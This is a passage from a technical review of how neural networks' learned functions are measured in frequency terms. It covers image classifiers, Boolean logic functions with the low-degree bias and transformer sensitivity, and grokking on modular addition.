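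On ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the six networks had test accuracies from 89.4% to 95.8%. The more accurate ones had less high-frequency content within classes and more between them. The same happened within a single architecture when Fridovich-Keil and colleagues changed how they trained it:

- Longer training lowered the fraction within classes and raised it between them.
- More training images lowered it within classes and raised it slightly between them.
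- Better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, lowered it within classes and widened the gap.
- Self-distillation, in which a new network learns from the outputs of an earlier one with the same architecture, lowered it within classes and raised it slightly between them.

Mixup, a type of augmentation, trains the network on blends of two images. Mild blending widened the gap, but strong blending narrowed it and lowered accuracy. This is useful evidence because it shows that the gap and accuracy can fall together as well as rise together.

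On ImageNet, they tested ten networks with accuracies from 64.3% to 81.7%. The gap between the two kinds of path widened during training in all ten. High-frequency content rose between classes, but it fell within classes in only some networks, such as the ResNets. In the two CoAtNets, which combine convolutions with the attention used in transformers, it also rose within classes, but more slowly than between them.

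Most of the ImageNet networks also varied faster within classes whose images differ a lot from one another, which makes sense if such classes need a more complicated function. The CoAtNets were again the exception, with no clear relation between a class's diversity and how fast they varied within it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues don't have an explanation for this.

### How accuracy affects the measurement

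Part of this pattern follows from accuracy itself. Because the pairs are random, some include an image that the network misclassifies. If errors are independent, a network with 89.4% accuracy misclassifies at least one endpoint on 20% of within-class paths, and one with 95.8% accuracy does so on 8%. On most of those paths the network has to change its answer somewhere, which adds high frequencies. The within-class fraction would therefore fall as accuracy rose even if the function were no smoother around correctly classified images. Using only pairs in which the network classifies both images correctly would remove this effect.

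The between-class fraction has a different problem. On a between-class path the two ends don't match, so the DFT adds false high frequencies. Suppose a path has 100 images and the probability of the first class drops from 1 to 0 halfway along, while the second class does the reverse. About 34% of the total magnitude is then above 0.05. If the probabilities instead change in a straight line from one end to the other, the figure is about 39%. The most gradual change possible scores higher than the sharpest one, because the artificial jump at the end contributes so much. (By energy, both figures are about 3%.)

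The between-class fraction also depends on the network's confidence. It drops from 34% to 29% if the probabilities in the sharp example switch between 0.7 and 0.1 instead of between 1 and 0, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other eight classes. Some of the rise in between-class frequency during training may therefore come from growing confidence. Real paths are less tidy than these examples, but a high between-class fraction is weak evidence of a sharp boundary. Measuring the length of path over which the network's answer changes would be more direct.

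### Why one overall share would hide the pattern

Two images drawn at random from ten equally common classes belong to different classes 90% of the time. With 1,000 equally common classes, this rises to 99.9%. An average over random paths therefore measures almost entirely what happens between classes.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one network has a high-frequency fraction of 10% within classes and 30% between them, and a more accurate one has 4% and 31%. The overall averages for ten classes are 28.0% and 28.3%. The more accurate network looks slightly less smooth overall, even though its high-frequency fraction within classes is less than half that of the other network.

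This may explain why *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, discussed in the previous section, found no correlation between accuracy and complexity in image classification. It measured complexity along paths between random training images. Most of these paths would have crossed from one class to another, so the measurement could easily have missed a relation within classes.

### High frequencies can fall again late in training

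Zhang and colleagues measured the function much closer to each image. For an image x, they chose a random direction v of length 1 and evaluated the network at 128 evenly spaced points from x − 0.5v to x + 0.5v. They took the DFT of each class's raw score, before it was converted to a probability, and averaged the squared magnitudes over the classes and 500 images. They then divided by the total to get the share of energy at each frequency. The measurement doesn't require labels, and rescaling the network's final scores doesn't change the shares.

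These paths are very short. With 3,072 inputs, a move of 0.5 in a random direction changes each colour value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly two brightness levels out of 255. The spectrum therefore describes how the network's output changes when faint noise is added to a photograph, whereas the paths used by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues run from one photograph to another.

Zhang and colleagues used this to study double descent, in which the test error falls, rises, and falls again as training continues. To make the effect stronger, they shuffled 10% of the training labels. They trained VGG and ResNet networks for 1,000 passes through SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

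At first the test error fell quickly, and the networks gave sensible answers for most of the shuffled examples instead of the wrong labels. Next they memorised the wrong labels, the test error rose, and the share of high-frequency energy rose quickly. Then the test error fell again and so did the high-frequency share, although the networks still fitted the wrong labels. The low-frequency share therefore rose a second time, after the rise and fall that Xu and Zhou describe.

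Zhang and colleagues built a small three-dimensional example to explain how a network can become smoother without forgetting the wrong labels. The training points lay on two line segments, one for each class, and one point was mislabelled. Along the segment containing that point, the network kept adding high frequencies to fit it. Along a perpendicular line through the segment, the network became smoother after memorising the point. Accuracy fell slightly on the segment and kept rising off it. In image networks, the second fall in test error could likewise come from smoothing in directions that the training data don't cover. This is plausible, but the example is too simple to be more than an illustration.

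The timing of the peak in high-frequency content could be useful in practice. For each training run, Zhang and colleagues used only training images to find when this peak occurred, and compared it with when test error peaked before its second fall. The two times had a correlation of 0.88 across the three datasets, two kinds of network and two levels of label noise. The timing of the high-frequency peak had a higher correlation, 0.92, with the moment when the network was memorising wrong labels fastest. The spectra of training and test images were also nearly the same, whereas training and test error often moved differently.

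Someone deciding when to stop training would usually prefer to predict the first minimum of the test error, where overfitting begins. Zhang and colleagues found no link between that point and the spectral peak. Their correlations also pool datasets that may differ in how long they take to learn, which can make the times of two events look more closely related than they are within any one dataset.

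### Smoothness and accuracy on new distributions

All of these measurements concern test images from the same distribution as the training images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues hoped that their methods would help with distribution shift and left the study of robust networks to later work. Several later papers come close to testing whether the methods help, but each changes either the measure or the kind of prediction.

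Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, measured something similar to smoothness within a class. They made ten altered copies of each test example and recorded the fraction to which the network gave the most common label. If the network labels eight of a photograph's ten copies "cat", the photograph's smoothness is 0.8, whether or not it shows a cat. For images, the alterations were standard augmentations or erased patches. For text, they included replacing words and translating a sentence into another language and back.

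They trained or collected 3,222 networks that classify images, rate product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested these networks on other image collections, product categories and kinds of writing, which gave over 100 pairs of training and test domains. Smoothness correlated strongly with out-of-distribution accuracy and did better than the alternative measures in all but one combination of setting and score.

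This is the best evidence here that a smoother function does better on new inputs, but it has limits as a forecast. Ng and colleagues measured smoothness on the new inputs themselves. This requires no labels, but it requires examples from the new distribution, so it can't provide a warning before the distribution changes. They also trained some of the text networks on deliberately wrong labels to widen the range of accuracies. Wrong labels can reduce both smoothness and accuracy, which may strengthen the correlation. A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly smooth, so the measure is meaningful only among networks that have learned the task, and Ng and colleagues excluded those that failed to fit their training data.

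Chang and colleagues report a less encouraging result for path measurements. Smoother activation functions improved their CLIP ResNet-50 on newly collected CIFAR-10 images (see the previous section). But the total variation of its output along paths between classes was 0.31 or 0.32 at every setting, so this measure would not have predicted the improvement. They did not report paths within classes.

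Milder smoothing worked best on artificially corrupted images, raising average accuracy from 79.7% to 81.3%. The stronger setting that was best for the new CIFAR-10 images lowered average accuracy on the corrupted ones from 79.7% to 78.6%. For shot noise, a kind of random speckle, it reduced accuracy from 38.6% to 26.2%.

Image frequency is no better as a general guide. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared many ImageNet networks and found that a preference for low image frequencies had no meaningful correlation with any kind of generalisation except resistance to attacks that use tiny pixel changes. A preference for high image frequencies had moderate to strong correlations with every kind of generalisation the paper tested. We can't draw conclusions about function frequency from these results.

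### Forecasting failure from the geometry of features

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to forecast OOD failure without using any OOD data. They looked at features, the numbers in the last layer before the network's final scores. Each image gives one point in the space of features, so each class forms a cloud of points, and they measured the shape of these clouds:

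- The effective dimension D counts roughly how many directions a cloud spreads in, giving more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes.
- The effective radius R is the spread of a cloud relative to its centre.
- The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and is low when the network has compressed the clouds more than it needed to.

Together they determine how many dimensions the classes need in order to stay separable. If one projects P clouds onto randomly chosen directions, a flat boundary can still separate them at least half the time as long as the number of directions is at least

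N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)).

A smaller D was a bad sign for new classes, even though it makes the classes easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties and optimisers. All the networks reached over 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. The researchers then froze each network's features and trained only a new final layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with a lower D and Ψ on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new classes, and both measures predicted the results much more consistently than CIFAR-10 accuracy did.

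They next took 20 architectures from a public library that offers an older and a newer set of weights for each. The newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy. D and Ψ clearly favoured one set of weights for 14 of the architectures, and that set was better in 92 of 126 comparisons on other datasets (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time over all 20 architectures.

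This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because always picking the older weights would have been right in about 67% of those 126 cases. D and Ψ favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and most of their advantage over this simple rule came from the remaining one. They also did badly on the two largest vision transformers, with one and four correct predictions out of nine. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence because they varied the training settings systematically.

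The forecast also depends on the kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 images but kept the same classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one. Untrained networks have a very high D and generalise poorly, so a high D isn't good in itself. Like the smoothness measured by Ng and colleagues, D is informative only when comparing networks that have learned the original task.

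These findings seem to conflict with the idea that a good classifier is smooth within each class. Xu and Zhou's experiments with ResNet-18 fit that idea. When they removed convolutional layers one group at a time, the deeper versions had higher validation accuracy, and the labels were a lower-frequency function of their features. But a network that gives every dog nearly the same features has lost the information it would need to tell breeds apart. That loss is harmless when the task is to recognise dogs, but it matters a lot when the new classes are breeds. The final probabilities can also be smooth without such compressed features, because the last layer can ignore differences that the features still contain.

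None of these papers used the frequency along within-class paths to predict OOD accuracy. A direct test would compare networks with equal test accuracy, using only pairs of images that every network classifies correctly. It would check separately how well the frequency predicts accuracy on new photographs of the same classes, corrupted photographs and new classes. Ng and colleagues' results suggest that smoother networks would do better on new photographs of the same classes, while Chou and colleagues' results suggest that the relation could disappear or reverse for new classes.

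## Logic functions: what low-degree learning implies for unseen inputs

Studies of image classifiers had to look for correlations between smoothness and accuracy on new data, because nobody can list all the photographs a classifier has never seen. A logic function of a few yes/no variables has few enough possible inputs to list them all. Researchers can therefore choose which inputs to leave out of training and work out in advance what a network biased toward low-degree functions should output for them.

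### A product with one case missing

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, call this setting generalisation on the unseen. They train a network on every input outside a chosen set until it fits them, then test it on the chosen set. A wrong answer therefore can't come from a shortage of other data or from too small a network. Many functions fit the training data, and the test shows which one the network learns.

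One of their targets is x1x2, the product of two inputs that are each +1 or −1. The network receives 15 inputs, and the other 13 have no effect on the answer. In training, at least one of x1 and x2 is always +1, so the pair (−1, −1) never appears. One of the factors 1 − x1 and 1 − x2 is then always zero, which gives

(1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 1 − x1 − x2 + x1x2 = 0.

On all the training data, x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1. The left side has degree 2 and the right side has degree 1. At (−1, −1), the left side is 1 but the right side is −3.

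These are not the only two functions that fit. Any answer at (−1, −1) is compatible with the training data, and once that answer is fixed, so is the whole function of x1 and x2:

| Answer at (−1, −1) | Learned function | Energy at degrees 0 and 1 | Squared error at (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 100% | 16 |
| −1 | (x1 + x2 − 1 + x1x2)/2 | 75% | 4 |
| 0 | (x1 + x2 − 1 + 3x1x2)/4 | 25% | 1 |
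| 1 (correct) | x1x2 | 0% | 0 |

All four functions have zero training error, but in this example a higher low-frequency share means a larger error on the unseen pair. The function that outputs 0 there has the least total energy of any that fits the training data, so a network that kept its outputs small would be off by only 1. A network biased toward low degrees is off by 4, and its output is three times as large in magnitude as any training label. Over ten runs, the transformer that Abbe and colleagues trained learned a function very close to x1 + x2 − 1.

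### The minimum-degree rule

An interpolator is a function that fits the training data exactly. The minimum-degree interpolator has the least possible energy at the highest degree, then the least possible at the next degree down, and so on. It is unique, because if two different interpolators had the same energy at every degree, their average would also fit the data and would have less energy. Abbe and colleagues propose that several kinds of network learn this function, or one close to it.

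Sometimes the rule replaces only part of the target. Suppose the target is the majority vote of three, (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, and the first two voters never both vote −1 in training. The expression x3(1 − x1)(1 − x2)/2 is then always zero, and adding it to the target cancels the degree-3 term:

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2.

If the first two voters later both vote −1 and the third votes +1, the majority is −1, but this function returns +1.

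In their most extreme example, the target is x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x3x1, and the training data contain only inputs for which x1x2x3 = 1. On those inputs x1x2 equals x3, x2x3 equals x1, and x3x1 equals x2, so the minimum-degree interpolator is x3 − 1.25x1 + 1.5x2. On the unseen half of the inputs, each of those equalities holds with a minus sign, so the interpolator always returns the negative of the right answer. The transformer learned a function very close to this interpolator.

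### Predicting the error from the target's spectrum

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, had already suggested a low-degree preference a year earlier, using a task called pointer value retrieval. The first few inputs form an address, which says which of the later inputs to look at, and the label depends only on those. In their smallest example, the label is x2x3 if x1 = +1 and x3x4 if x1 = −1. Its Fourier expansion is

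(x2x3 + x3x4 + x1x2x3 − x1x3x4)/2.

One input was frozen, so it had the same value throughout training. With x2 frozen at +1, a network can drop x2 from every product that contains it, which lowers the degree by one. The resulting function returns x3 instead of x2x3 when x1 = +1, and is still correct when x1 = −1. If x2 is −1 at test time, the network therefore gets half of the answers wrong, namely those where x1 = +1.

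That fraction is the influence of x2, the probability that flipping x2 changes the target's output. It equals the total energy of the products that contain x2, here 1/4 + 1/4, as in the calculation of average sensitivity. So if a network follows the low-degree rule, one can calculate its error rate on the unseen inputs from the target's spectrum, without training the network. In their experiments, the errors of fully connected networks and transformers were quite close to the predicted ones.

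A person might have guessed the right rule from the same data, because "multiply the two inputs at the address" is a shorter description than "multiply them at one address but copy a single input at the other". Abbe and colleagues point out that a preference for short descriptions could therefore have given a better answer than a preference for low degree. Both are preferences for simplicity, but a different function counts as simpler under each.

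### Why low degrees are cheaper

The 2023 paper proves the rule for networks with one very wide hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. With d inputs, a typical random unit has energy of about 1/dᵏ in any particular product of degree k. Building a degree-k product with energy e from such units therefore requires output weights whose squares add up to about e·dᵏ, ignoring constant factors. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest such sum, so it favours low-degree products when they can fit the data.

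The x1x2 example shows how strong the preference is. Consider the mixture

(1 − α)(x1 + x2 − 1) + αx1x2,

which fits the training data for any α. Its cost is about (1 − α)²(2d + 1) + α²d², and this is smallest when α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)². For 15 inputs α is about 0.12, and the answer at (−1, −1) is −2.5. For 100 inputs α is about 0.02 and the answer is −2.9. Abbe and colleagues call α the leakage, and they did see a small amount of it in their random networks with 15 inputs. Their theorem says that it vanishes as the number of inputs grows, as long as the target depends on a fixed number of them.

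The theorem also requires units that respond to every degree in the target. Units that square their input express degrees 1 and 2 about equally, so they do not favour degree 1. ReLU units respond weakly to odd degrees from 3 upwards. When the target was x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6 with x1 frozen at +1, a random ReLU network replaced x1x2x3 with x2x3, as the rule predicts. But it gave x1x4x5x6 and x4x5x6 equal weight instead of favouring the degree-3 term.

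Abbe and colleagues have two more proofs for linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. These proofs cover only linear targets with one frozen input. A frozen input acts as a constant, so the network can fit its effect with either that input's weight or the offset of the last layer. If all the starting weights are tiny, the offset learns much faster and accounts for almost all of that effect. One proof covers networks of any depth in which each input has its own chain of weights, and the other covers fully connected networks with two layers. For deeper fully connected networks, the claim is a conjecture supported by experiments.

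### Networks that break the rule

The evidence for transformers is experimental. The transformers that followed the rule best were encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers followed it less closely, learning a mixture of the low-degree function and the true one. Very wide two-layer networks, scaled so that their hidden units change substantially in training, also learned a mixture. Large learning rates moved both kinds of network further from the low-degree function.

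Language models that generate text usually have causal attention, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues tested transformers with causal attention on products of two inputs out of 16, with one of the two frozen. When they removed the position labels that mark where each input is, the leakage depended on where the two inputs were. For the product of the first two inputs, it was 0.55 if the first was frozen and about zero if the second was. Most other placements gave a leakage of 0.06 or less. With the position labels restored, the largest leakage was 0.17. These networks learned from labelled examples rather than by predicting the next word, so we can't tell from these results how far the rule applies to language models.

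The rule can also fail when the network has no irrelevant inputs. A transformer trained on the product of four inputs, with one frozen, almost recovered the true function when those four were its only inputs. When the researchers added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the degree-3 function instead. This is consistent with the estimate above, in which low-degree functions are much easier to learn only when d is large.

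Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, studied inputs that can take more than two values. Their motivating task is again to multiply x1 by x2, but the inputs are now whole numbers, and every training example has x1 = 1 or x2 = 1. The function x1 + x2 − 1 still fits the training data, but random networks no longer learn it reliably, and transformers sometimes learn a function of higher degree.

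The failure also occurs in an even simpler case, where the right answer is always 1. In training, the first input, x1, is always 1, and the other inputs take at least three values. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, which is correct. Yet they prove that a wide random network with units of the form (1 + z)² converges to 0.4x1 + 0.6 as the number of inputs grows, so its output at x1 = −1 approaches 0.2 instead of 1.

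Pushkin and colleagues restored the rule for random networks either by making the random weights extremely small or by representing the possible values as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With two values, these points are +1 and −1. So the rule is a good guide for yes/no inputs, but much less certain for inputs with several numerical values.

### Longer inputs, a curriculum and two penalties

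The low-degree rule helps explain why networks that learn a task on short inputs often fail on longer ones. Abbe and colleagues study parity, the product of all the inputs, and treat the number of −1s as the length. Suppose a network learns the parity of 15 inputs from examples with at most one −1. The function x1 + x2 + … + x15 − 14 fits these examples, because it gives 1 when no input is −1 and −1 when exactly one is. But with two −1s it gives −3 instead of 1, and with 15 it gives −29 instead of −1.

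More generally, if each training example for a parity of k inputs has at most r of those inputs equal to −1, a function of degree r or lower fits the data. Abbe and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree interpolator's mean squared error is larger than the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For k = 15 and r = 10, this bound is about a million, whereas a function that always outputs zero has an error of 1. They also trained fully connected networks on parity with different values of r. When r was lower, the learned function had less energy at degree 15 and more at low degrees.

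They turn the same preference into a training method, the degree curriculum:

1. Train only on the examples with at most r values of −1, starting with a small r, until the loss falls below a threshold.
2. Raise r and train again on the larger set.
3. Continue until the set includes all the training examples.

At each stage the network can fit the data with a function of degree at most r, and at the next stage it can build on the products it has already learned. With this method, a fully connected network learned the parity of 30 inputs. The same network didn't learn it from examples in random order, even with 100,000 of them. However, random inputs rarely have few −1s. Only 31 of the roughly one billion inputs of length 30 have at most one −1, so the method suits cases where the trainer can choose the examples.

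The curriculum speeds up learning but doesn't correct answers on unseen inputs, because its last stage needs examples of every length. To address that problem, Abbe and colleagues tried a penalty based on symmetry. They arranged 15 input variables in a circle and made the target the sum of all products of three neighbours. The training data left out every input that began with three −1s. The minimum-degree interpolator is off by 8 on those inputs, which make up one eighth of the total, so its mean squared error over all inputs is 64/8 = 8. A transformer trained normally had an error of 8.14.

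They then added a term to the loss that grows when shuffling the inputs changes the output, and the error dropped to 0.95. This penalty requires no labels, so it can be applied directly to the unseen inputs, but the trainer has to know that symmetry is relevant. It is also slightly too strict in this case, because it favours functions that stay the same under any reordering, when the target stays the same only under rotations of the circle.

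A penalty can also act directly on the spectrum. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) propose one in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer* to counter networks' preference for low degrees. When there are many input variables, such a penalty has to avoid computing the whole spectrum. Pushing a network towards higher degrees helps only if the target has energy there, which is usually unknown for inputs left out of training.

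### Transformers with sparse targets and wrong labels

When the target does have low degree, the same preference can be an advantage. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads its inputs one at a time and keeps a running memory. They measured average sensitivity and divided it by the number of inputs, so parity scores 1 and a random function scores about 0.5.

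With large random weights, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, though it was somewhat lower in transformers. Sensitivity rose in both as they trained on 1,000 strings of 40 inputs with random labels, but the transformers still had lower sensitivity when they fitted all the labels.

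The next targets were sparse, which means that only a few of the inputs matter. Given 30,000 training examples of the parity of 4 inputs out of 40, transformers learned the right function, while LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new strings. For the parity of all 40 inputs, LSTMs learned the function easily and transformers struggled even to fit the training data. Full parity suits an LSTM well because it can compute the function by storing a single sign and reversing it at every −1.

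When 10% of the training labels for a sparse parity were wrong, the transformers still reached 100% accuracy on new strings and about 90% on the training data, which shows that they had learned the rule without fitting the errors. Some began to fit the errors after much longer training. On ten random functions that each depended on 5 of 50 inputs, again with 10% wrong labels, the transformers generalised perfectly every time, while the LSTMs mostly memorised the labels.

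Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the transformers' low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain their success on sparse functions. Transformers failed on the same sparse parity with only 1,000 examples, and they didn't generalise well when 5 of 100 inputs mattered. On strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs did about equally well. In sentiment classification, where a network judges whether a review is positive, transformers didn't have consistently lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

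### Why transformers struggle with parity

Researchers have constructed a transformer by hand that computes parity. According to Hahn and Rofin, parity is still difficult for transformers because the weights that work are isolated, so almost any small change to them ruins the answer.

Attention combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. Flipping one of n inputs usually changes such an average by only about 1/n, but it always flips the parity. Layer normalisation can amplify the small change because it divides the numbers in a layer by their spread. To compute parity on long inputs, the weights have to make this spread extremely small. A slight change to the weights makes the spread larger again, and the output loses most of its sensitivity to single flips.

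Hahn and Rofin prove this for transformer encoders that are wide compared with their depth. For outputs of ±1 and very long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights changes the output by a mean square of at least

(average sensitivity)/n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. For parity the ratio is 1. For majority it is about 0.8/√n, which tends to zero, and for a function that copies its first input it is 1/n. Because average sensitivity is also the energy-weighted mean degree, a transformer whose learned function has much of its energy at degrees comparable to n must have fragile weights.

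On inputs of 4 to 30 bits, transformers trained on parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those trained on majority or on copying the first bit hardly changed. In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of length 10, with labels from a random function. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones over all 1,024 strings, especially with the smaller training sets. New transformers trained to reproduce these learned functions were also less fragile than ones trained on the true functions.

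Writing out intermediate steps avoids the problem. If a transformer outputs the parity of the first input, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous answer and one new input, so the sensitivity of a single step stays the same however long the string is. Transformers trained this way had low fragility even at lengths of about 300. So a low-degree preference in a single pass through the network doesn't limit what the network can compute over many passes.

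### What random transformers compute

Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the neighbourhood of a given set of weights. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a result about all possible weights within fixed limits. They count sensitivity-zero strings, meaning those on which no single bit flip changes the answer. Parity has none, and neither does a function that copies its first input. Majority has very many, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the count is nearly tied.

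They prove that a transformer with random weights, width D and L layers has, with probability 1, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

sensitivity-zero strings of length N, once N is large enough. The weights that compute parity correctly at all lengths therefore make up a zero fraction of the space of weights. Low-sensitivity functions aren't simply more common, either. A completely random function has about a 37% chance of having no sensitivity-zero strings at all.

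The theorem allows layer normalisation to divide by an arbitrarily small spread. Practical transformers add a small constant to prevent division by zero, which makes the limit stricter. With this constant, no transformer with bounded weights can separate the two answers by a fixed margin on arbitrarily long inputs, unless the function gives the same answer for every input.

These results apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the required length may be far beyond anything used in practice. The theorem rules out copying the first input just as it rules out parity, yet Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that copied it reliably at moderate lengths. The results also concern randomly chosen weights, not trained ones. Kövér and colleagues cite work linking random weights to training and observe a low-sensitivity bias in their trained transformers as well, but they haven't proved that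 training must fail.

The guaranteed number of strings is also too small to determine the spectrum. For a width of 4,096, 32 layers and 1,000 inputs, the formula guarantees about 10¹⁷⁷ of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible strings. A function could differ from parity on only that many strings, have almost all its energy at degree 1,000, and still meet the bound. The evidence that random transformers usually have low sensitivity comes from the experiments, where most strings had sensitivities close to zero.

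### Learning from noisy inputs

Wrong labels did little harm to the transformers in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) study errors in the inputs instead. They compute each label from a clean string, then flip each bit of the string with probability p. The network trains on these noisy strings and is tested on whether it has learned the true function for clean ones.

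Suppose the target is +1 only if x1 and x2 are both +1, and the noise rate is 30%. When the network receives two +1s, the chance that both were +1 originally is 0.7² = 0.49. The best guess is therefore −1, as it is for every other pair, so a network that predicts the noisy data as accurately as possible has learned the constant function −1.

The Fourier expansion shows why noise favours simpler functions. The target is (−1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/2, and averaging over the noise multiplies each degree-k coefficient by (1 − 2p)ᵏ. At p = 0.3, the degree-1 coefficients shrink to 40% of their original values and the degree-2 coefficient to 16%. The best guess for each input is the sign of the resulting sum. At (1, 1), the sum is (−1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.16)/2 = −0.02, so the best guess is −1, although the target is 1. Parity and the majority of an odd number of inputs are exceptions. Parity has only one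 term, and shrinking that term never changes its sign.

A random function of n inputs has an average sensitivity of about 0.5n. Peters and colleagues calculate that, for large n, the best guess at such a function from noisy data is simpler, with an average sensitivity of about 0.43n at 10% noise and 0.24n at 30%.

In the experiments, transformers did well on parity and odd majorities, the two exceptional kinds of function. For majorities of 3 or 5 inputs, at modest noise rates, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 inputs, transformers usually failed to learn the target, and they did worse when the best guess was much less sensitive than the target. Testing only parity and odd majorities would therefore overstate how well transformers handle noisy inputs. An ordinary validation score would also miss these failures, because the transformers'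 accuracy on new noisy strings was close to the best possible.

Much of this failure would affect any network that minimises its error on noisy data. To isolate the transformers' own bias, Peters and colleagues chose a target that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive alternative. The transformers converged to the alternative. When they added a loss term that rewarded high sensitivity, some transformers learned the target, but only if the reward's strength was within a narrow range.

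The reward wasn't enough to recover the majority function of 4 inputs out of 30 at 32% noise, where the simpler function is far more accurate on the noisy data than the true one. The paper also notes that the best guess differs from the target only at fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not reach, and that its experiments used only independent flips on uniformly random strings.

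## Modular addition: delayed generalisation without a low-frequency preference

Parity is addition modulo 2, because it depends only on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Modular addition is the same task with a larger modulus, usually a prime. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7, because sums wrap round to zero at 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and chooses one of 113 answers. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

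In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers soon memorise the training part of such a table, but stay inaccurate on the held-out sums for thousands more steps before becoming accurate quite suddenly. They called this grokking. Test accuracy barely changes during the delay, so grokking is a good case for checking whether a function's spectrum can reveal something that ordinary tests don't.

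### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, with weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. It memorised the training pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. The trained network does the following:

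1. It converts a into cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few frequencies k, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these into waves in a + b, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, the sum over k of A_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and picks the answer with the highest score. A_k is the weight it gives to frequency k.

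At the right answer every cosine equals 1. The waves repeat every 113, so the wrapping round takes care of itself.

This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5, an answer too large by 1 would score about −2.0, and one too large by 8 would score about 1.4. Using several frequencies makes the right answer stand out, whereas with frequency 14 alone it would score 1 and the answer too large by 8 would score 0.998.

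The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing every frequency except these five lowered it by 70%.

### Progress before test accuracy moves

Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier checkpoints to see when the network had started to use these five frequencies. They took a Fourier transform of the scores over all pairs (a, b), so they were measuring the learned function itself, and computed two losses:

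- The restricted loss keeps only the constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It falls as these waves become able to give the right answers on their own.
- The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs, where it rises as the network comes to rely less on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised. The network had already learned the general method by then, but according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise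 from the memorised solution had been interfering with it.

The two losses therefore showed progress thousands of passes before the test loss did. But Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network, so they could compute these losses only in hindsight. They also say they can't predict when the jump will come.

Using losses rather than accuracies also matters. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) repeated the analysis modulo 197 with restricted and excluded accuracies, which closely tracked ordinary test accuracy. A rise in the right answer's score doesn't change accuracy until that score is the highest.

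### Why no frequency is low

The possible frequencies run from 1 to 56. This network's apparent preference for middle and high ones depends entirely on how we number the tokens.

Suppose we relabel every number by multiplying it by 14, modulo 113. Addition still works, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b), and no two numbers get the same label, because 113 is prime. A wave of frequency 14 in the old labels has frequency 1 in the new ones. The other key frequencies, 35, 41, 42 and 52, become 54, 11, 3 and 36. If the five have equal energy, the low-frequency share at a cutoff of 12 rises from 0% to 60%, although the learned function is the same. A different multiplier could have moved any other of the 56 frequencies to 1. *What is a true spectra of a finite Fourier transform* (2018) treats it as a general fact that finite Fourier transforms depend on a choice of labelling, and that changing the labelling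 reorders the spectrum.

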